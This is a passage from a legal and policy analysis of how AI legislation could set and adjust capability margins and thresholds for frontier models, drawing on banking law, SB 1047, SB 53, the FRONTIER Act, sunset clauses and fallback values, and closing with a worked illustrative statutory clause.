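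Under EU law, this clause would be a power to amend the act, which Article 290 permits for non-essential elements. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a power to supplement an act does not let the Commission amend its text, so the clause would have to grant a power to amend. It would also have to state a purpose, such as keeping the margin in line with new evidence of what tests miss. Adding that purpose to a US version of the clause would answer the strongest objection to the adjustment power there.

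## Floors, adjustable ranges, review duties and expiry dates

A regulator with power to adjust a capability margin needs limits on that power, and developers need to know which number applies while it decides. Legislatures often address both problems by fixing part of the number, or fixing it for a time, and leaving the rest to a body that can move faster. US banking law already does this. Several frontier AI bills would too, though few have taken effect.

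### A floor or a range in statute

The simplest way to divide the decision is for a statute to set a floor, such as a margin of at least 8 points, and let an agency demand more. A true floor allows no exceptions, unlike the tenfold children's safety factor, which EPA can replace when it has reliable data. A floor stops an agency from cutting the margin below 8 under pressure, but doesn't stop it from leaving the margin at 8 whatever the evidence shows.

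A range adds an upper limit. In 2018 Congress told the three federal banking agencies to develop a community bank leverage ratio "of not less than 8 percent and not more than 10 percent". The ratio is a bank's core capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its total assets. A qualifying bank with less than $10 billion in assets whose ratio exceeds the level the agencies set may skip more complicated calculations that weight each asset by its risk. The agencies chose 9%, starting in January 2020. A bank with $5 billion in assets and $460 million in core capital has a ratio of 9.2%, so it could qualify at 9% but not at 10%.

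In March 2020 Congress ordered the agencies to lower the ratio to 8% until the end of that year at the latest. They did so within two weeks through an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. They then raised the ratio to 8.5% for 2021 and back to 9% from 2022. In November 2025 they proposed lowering it permanently to 8%, the lowest level the 2018 law allows.

The range kept all these changes within limits that Congress had already debated, but it didn't make the agencies quick to use their power. They could have chosen 8% themselves in 2020, but Congress ordered it.

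Suppose an AI law set a range of 8 to 12 points and an agency chose 10. If better testing cut the elicitation gap from 4 points to 2, the right margin would be 8, which the agency could adopt. If instead new tools began to add 2 points a month rather than 1, the right margin would be 16, but the agency could go only to 12, which would put the trigger score at 58. Models that scored between 54 and 57 would have no duty, although they could reach the capability threshold of 70 before their retest.

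Congress argued over two percentage points in banking, even though supervisors have decades of data on how much capital failed banks had. Nobody has comparable data on elicitation gains, so a legislature that wanted its range to last would have to make it much wider, perhaps 5 to 30 points. An agency could then choose a trigger score anywhere from 40 to 65, guided mostly by the statute's stated purpose.

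Bank regulators also apply their range to a figure that every bank calculates by the same accounting rules. A range of points for AI capability margins likewise needs a common test first.

### A number that applies until someone acts

A legislature can also set a starting number and let an agency replace it. The law then works from its first day, before the agency has hired anyone.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set interim thresholds above which developers had to report on their models. It told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would replace them. The interim thresholds covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if developers trained them mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. Commerce proposed its own conditions in September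 2024 but had not made them final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the interim thresholds were the only ones that ever applied.

The final text of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had a more precise version, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes in full. Until 1 January 2027 the bill would have covered two kinds of model:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million
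- models that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million

From that date, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by regulation. If it had not done so in time, the original definition would have stayed "operative until the regulation is adopted".

Without that last provision, the law might have had no definition if the agency had missed its date. A capability margin needs the same protection, for example "10 points until the agency sets another figure".

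A permanent placeholder removes any urgency to replace it. Whoever prefers the starting number gains from delay and can lobby, comment at length or sue. If the right margin has risen to 16, developers with models that score between 54 and 59 would rather the agency never finished. If it has fallen to 8, developers want a quick decision, and groups that favour wide margins have reason to slow the agency down.

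The two placeholders also gave regulators different amounts of discretion. Commerce could have replaced the compute test with different conditions, while California's agency could only have changed the compute numbers in an otherwise fixed definition.

### Formulas that adjust themselves

An earlier version of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered models trained with enough computation to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Bullock and colleagues explain that the drafters meant this to "future-proof" the bill. As algorithms improved, the computation threshold would have fallen without a vote or any agency action.

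Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. Matching the 2024 benchmark would take 10^26 operations in 2024, 5 × 10^25 in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would be covered by the indexed threshold but not by a fixed threshold of 10^26.

The formula had two weaknesses. It relied on "benchmarks commonly used" to measure general performance but did not specify which ones or who would settle disputes. Because its reference point stayed in 2024, the law would also have covered more and more developers whose models were well behind the frontier.

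After companies and others objected that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost floor. The floor adjusted coverage in the opposite direction, dropping models as computation got cheaper. Suppose a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations costs $150 million, and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. Two years later the same run costs $73.5 million, and an equally capable model is no longer covered. Bullock and colleagues describe the May version as a guard against covering too few models and the final version as a guard against covering too many.

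A legislature could index a capability margin by writing into the statute that it equals the latest elicitation gap plus the latest monthly gain multiplied by the months until the next test. An index works well when an independent body publishes the input regularly and by a settled method. US Social Security payments rise each year with consumer prices because the government measures those prices every month. No such series exists for elicitation gains. If developers supplied the figures, an index would give their unchecked estimates legal force and carry every measurement error into the trigger score.

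### Powers that work in only one direction

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the thresholds that decide which developers the Act covers, but not to lower them. The thresholds are for compute (10^26 operations), revenue and AI spending.

The section's criteria can conflict with that limit. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms usually reduce the computation a dangerous model needs. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations presented a catastrophic risk, the criteria would support a threshold below that figure, but the Under Secretary could not adopt one.

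King, who otherwise supports the bill, makes this objection. He doubts that progress will always come from bigger training runs, and he wants Congress at least to permit changes in both directions. He would also let a model qualify by scoring high on any one of several authoritative benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update.

The sponsors might want the agency to have the power to raise the computation threshold because, as training runs grow, a threshold meant for a handful of models will cover many more. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that developers can also reach similar capability with less computation as training becomes more efficient. The threshold can therefore cover some harmless models while missing some dangerous ones, and an agency cannot fix both errors by moving it in either direction.

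An upward-only power does give smaller developers certainty. A company below the threshold knows that only an act of Congress can bring it under the law, and it can invest on that basis.

Narrowing a capability margin releases developers from duties, as raising a compute threshold does. The equivalent of section 3(f) would therefore be a power to narrow the margin but never to widen it. If the monthly gain doubled, an agency with that power could not widen the margin, and a model that scored 58 would pass 70 after four months.

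A power to widen the margin but never narrow it has the opposite defect. Suppose a surge of new techniques justifies a 16-point margin for a year and then subsides. The margin stays at 16, and developers whose models score between 54 and 59 remain under a duty that the evidence no longer supports.

Measurement error makes both defects worse, because an agency that can move the margin in only one direction can never correct an error in that direction. Suppose the right margin stays at 10 points, the agency estimates it every quarter with a standard error of 4 points, and it adopts every estimate the law allows. The table shows the resulting average margin.

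| Power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen only | 14.2 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Narrow only | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

After five years under the narrow-only power, the margin would no longer cover the 4 points testers miss on the day of the test. The trigger score would be 67.5, so the model that scored 63 would have no duty, although it could pass 70 three months later. Under the widen-only power, the trigger score would be 52.5, so a model that scored 53 would have the duty, although its ability would reach only 63 by the retest.

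The drift would be smaller if the agency acted less often and on better estimates. If it moved the margin once a year, based on the average of four quarterly estimates, the widen-only margin would average about 12.3 points after five years and the narrow-only margin about 7.7. Developers would probably accept that much drift more readily than the public should, because the narrow-only margin would leave dangerous models uncovered.

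Letting an agency widen a margin quickly but narrow it only slowly, or on stronger evidence, avoids the drift. Section 3(f) already slows narrowing, perhaps by accident. A new threshold takes effect no earlier than 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise after that. Because the Under Secretary can only raise thresholds, the delay keeps existing duties in place for another six months.

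The same delay would do harm if it applied to a wider margin. If an agency finished a rule in six months, the new margin would take effect after about twelve months instead of seven. In the earlier comparison, where testers scored a new model at 58 every three months while the gain ran at 2 points a month, three models instead of one would pass 70 without the duty.

The bill's other updating power, the yearly review of framework requirements under section 3(b), allows changes in either direction. If a capability margin counted as part of those requirements, the one-way limit would not apply to it.

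### Reviews that change nothing

A review clause makes someone look at a number by a certain date. It rarely makes anyone change it.

California's SB 53 contains a mild review duty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and tell the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department should favour definitions that match federal law where that fits the statute's purposes, and it must take advice from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, not how far below a dangerous capability a duty should begin, so even a thorough review could leave out margins. The department's recommendations also have no effect until the legislature passes a bill.

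The FRONTIER Act makes the Under Secretary both reviewer and decision-maker. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. Even a decision against an increase must be published, which gives critics a document to dispute and perhaps challenge in court. But the clause requires a decision only about increases, so the Under Secretary could comply by explaining why the 10^26 threshold should not go up, without addressing whether it is already too high to catch dangerous models.

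Reviewers also need new evidence. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-examining their rules and also organise the research needed to do so. They examined some thirty US environmental, health and safety programmes where they thought it was likely, and found it in only a handful. One was the EPA's programme for limiting particulate matter, in which the government pays for studies of the health effects between reviews.

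Even that programme ran years late, as its review record shows. An initial survey of this kind cannot show whether planned adaptation leads to better rules, but it does suggest that legislatures and agencies seldom plan for the research. For a capability margin, the research is the harder part, since nobody appears to have published a measured monthly gain.

A law could require regular measurements of how much new tools and prompts raise the scores of existing models. An agency could require developers to keep a few older models available and retest them every quarter with the best tools and prompts then in use. If an unchanged model scored 58 in January and 61 in April, new techniques would have added about 1 point a month. After a year the agency would have four readings per model, and after several years it could tell whether the rate was rising. Retesting would cost little compared with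 training a model. The main difficulty would be keeping the test unchanged while the tools improved.

### Letting the law, the power or the number expire

A sunset clause goes further than a review clause, because the provision it covers ends if nobody acts. Supporters of a temporary law must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas a permanent law continues until a majority repeals it. In his 2007 article *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that lawmakers should lean towards temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. They can act early on thin evidence, learn from the result, and decide again when they know more. An approaching expiry date also gives agencies and companies that want renewal a reason to share what they have learned.

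Frontier AI fits that description. But those who want the protection must make the case for renewing it, and a good margin leaves little evidence that it worked. If safeguards begin in time and no catastrophe follows, opponents can cite the years without one as proof that the duty was unnecessary.

Renewal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It reached its ten-year expiry date in September 2025 and lapsed for about six weeks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal.

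The effect of an expiry date on a capability margin depends on what expires. The table shows four versions, assuming that nobody acts before the expiry date. Each uses the base example, in which the threshold is 70, the margin is 10, and three models have scored 58, 63 and 71.

| What expires | What remains | Trigger score | Models with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole law | Nothing | None | None |
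| The agency's power to change the margin | The last margin, 10 | 60 | 63 and 71 |
| The number, with no fallback | The threshold alone | 70 | 71 |
| The number, with a fallback of 16 | A wider margin | 54 | 58, 63 and 71 |

An expiry date on the whole law is the harshest kind, because after that date the law no longer covers even models over the threshold. If only the delegated power expires, the margin stays at its last value. The European Commission's five-year power over the AI Act's thresholds avoids this because it renews automatically if nobody objects.

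When only the number expires, who gains from delay depends on the fallback. Developers gain if there is none, so they have strong reason to withhold evidence and prolong the argument. With a fallback of 16 points, developers whose models score between 54 and 59 want the agency to finish on time, and they have a reason to hand over test results that support a narrower margin.

Congress has used a fallback this way with hazardous waste. In 1984 it told EPA to set treatment standards, in stages ending in May 1990, for wastes that companies were burying in landfills. If EPA missed the final date, the law would ban land disposal of any wastes that still had no standard. Companies that needed landfills therefore wanted the standards finished, and EPA issued the last group by the deadline. Under the Clean Air Act, a missed review date leaves the old limit in place, and EPA has usually finished those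 reviews years late.

The comparison is imperfect because the hazardous waste deadlines were one-time and the air reviews recur. A strict fallback can also rush an agency into weak work. Still, the comparison shows that Congress can change how a slow agency behaves by making delay costly to the industry it regulates.

An expiry date can work against regulation or in favour of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 and later reworked into the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The states would then have regained that power unless Congress acted.

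Three years of preemption would be a long time given how quickly elicitation improves. If a federal rule set the margin at 10 points when it should have been 16, and no federal body corrected it, states could not widen it until preemption ended. On the same assumptions as before, with a new model scoring 58 every three months, eleven models would pass 70 without the duty applying to them by then, even if a state had a law ready to take effect that day.

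Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the provision on similar grounds, telling Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. In December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia attributed the three-year term to the current bill, but Rep. Trahan's office lists no expiry date for preemption in its summary of the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws, which makes an expiry date less important because a state could widen a margin from the start.

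Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire quickly, and the Secretary of Commerce may renew a final order only on a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could adjust capability margins in a similar way. It might widen a margin from 10 points to 16 overnight after a single alarming result, with the change lapsing after 90 days unless the agency confirmed the result. Officials could then act on thin evidence without making a mistake permanent. However, confirming an elicitation result may take longer than 90 days, and a lapse in the meantime would free models from safeguards they turn out to need.

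### An illustrative clause

The text below combines a floor, an evidence trigger, a deadline and a fallback value. It assumes the statute already describes a dangerous capability, names a test and sets the capability threshold at 70. The numbers are invented, as in the base example.

> (1) The capability margin is 10 points. The agency may change it by rule to cover ability that tests miss and ability that people are likely to add before a model's next test. The margin may not fall below 8 points.
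>
> (2) If two approved evaluators, working independently, report in the same quarter that the margin should be at least 3 points wider, or at least 3 points narrower, the agency must decide within 90 days whether to change it, and publish its reasons. A rule that widens the margin may take effect before public comment.
>
> (3) If the reports support a wider margin and the agency misses the deadline, the margin is 16 points until the agency publishes its decision.
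>
> (4) A wider margin applies at once to models already tested. A narrower margin takes effect 180 days after publication.

On the first day, the margin is 10 and the trigger score is 60, so the duty applies to the models that scored 63 and 71 but not to the one that scored 58.

Now suppose new techniques begin to add 2 points a month. One evaluator reports on the day the third model scores 58, another reports a month later, and both put the right margin at 16. If the agency does nothing by about the end of the fourth month, paragraph 3 sets the margin at 16 and the trigger score at 54. The duty then applies to the model that scored 58 at about the time its estimated ability reaches 70.

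If the second report took two months instead of one, the duty would apply a month late. A shorter deadline would help, but an ordinary US rule takes about six months by the fastest estimate. An agency could meet even a 90-day deadline only because paragraph 2 lets a wider margin take effect before the public comments on it. In 2020 the banking agencies issued such a rule in less than two weeks, though Congress had already told them which number to use.

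From the day the law passes, a company whose model scores between 54 and 59 knows that the margin may rise to 16, and it can prepare its security before anyone orders it to. The agency could choose an even wider margin, but it would have to explain why.

Evidence can also support a smaller margin. Suppose testers improve until they miss only 2 points, and the monthly gain falls to half a point. The right margin is then 2 + (0.5 × 6) = 5 points. The reports oblige the agency to decide, but it can lower the margin only to the floor of 8, for a trigger score of 62, and only after 180 days. The model that scored 63 would still have the duty, although its estimated ability is 65 and would reach only 68 by the retest. The floor therefore burdens a model that would stay below the threshold, which is a drawback of setting a limit that an agency under pressure cannot remove.

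False alarms should be manageable. If the right margin is 10 points and each evaluator's estimate has a standard error of 4 points, one evaluator will estimate 13 or more about 23% of the time. Two independent evaluators will both do so about 5% of the time, or roughly once in five years of quarterly reports. The agency would then have to issue a written decision, and developers would face 6 points of unnecessary margin only if it missed its deadline.

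The calculation fails if the evaluators make the same mistake, for instance by using the same weak scaffold. It also fails if developers choose and pay them, since reports drift towards the answer a client wants, as they did with the Gujarat auditors. An agency could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. An agency that approved only one evaluator would never face the deadline, so the statute should set a minimum number and let any listed evaluator report without an invitation.

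The clause is safer on delegation grounds than automatic adoption of a private standard, because the legislature chooses the figures 10, 8 and 16 and a private report never sets one. The evaluators can trigger the deadline, but the agency decides. Developers might still object that two private bodies can bring the 16-point margin into force if the agency publishes no decision. The government would answer that the legislature chose the figure and the agency could have kept it from taking effect by publishing one decision.

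The fallback value is the hardest number to defend. Sixteen points is the right margin if the monthly gain doubles to 2 points. If the gain tripled to 3 points, the right margin would be 4 + (3 × 6) = 22, and models that scored between 48 and 53 would fall outside the margin even after the fallback applied. A legislature could choose 22, but developers would carry a heavier burden whenever an agency missed its deadline for an unrelated reason, such as a government shutdown. The legislature could also pause the deadline during a shutdown, which would protect developers but leave the margin too narrow until the shutdown ended.

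None of the paragraphs covers what happens when every new model scores close to 100 on a test. A fifth paragraph could make the choice of test expire every two years unless the agency confirmed that the test still separated dangerous models from the rest. That paragraph would also need a fallback, but while a legislature can set a fallback number years ahead, it cannot write a test for abilities that no model has yet shown.
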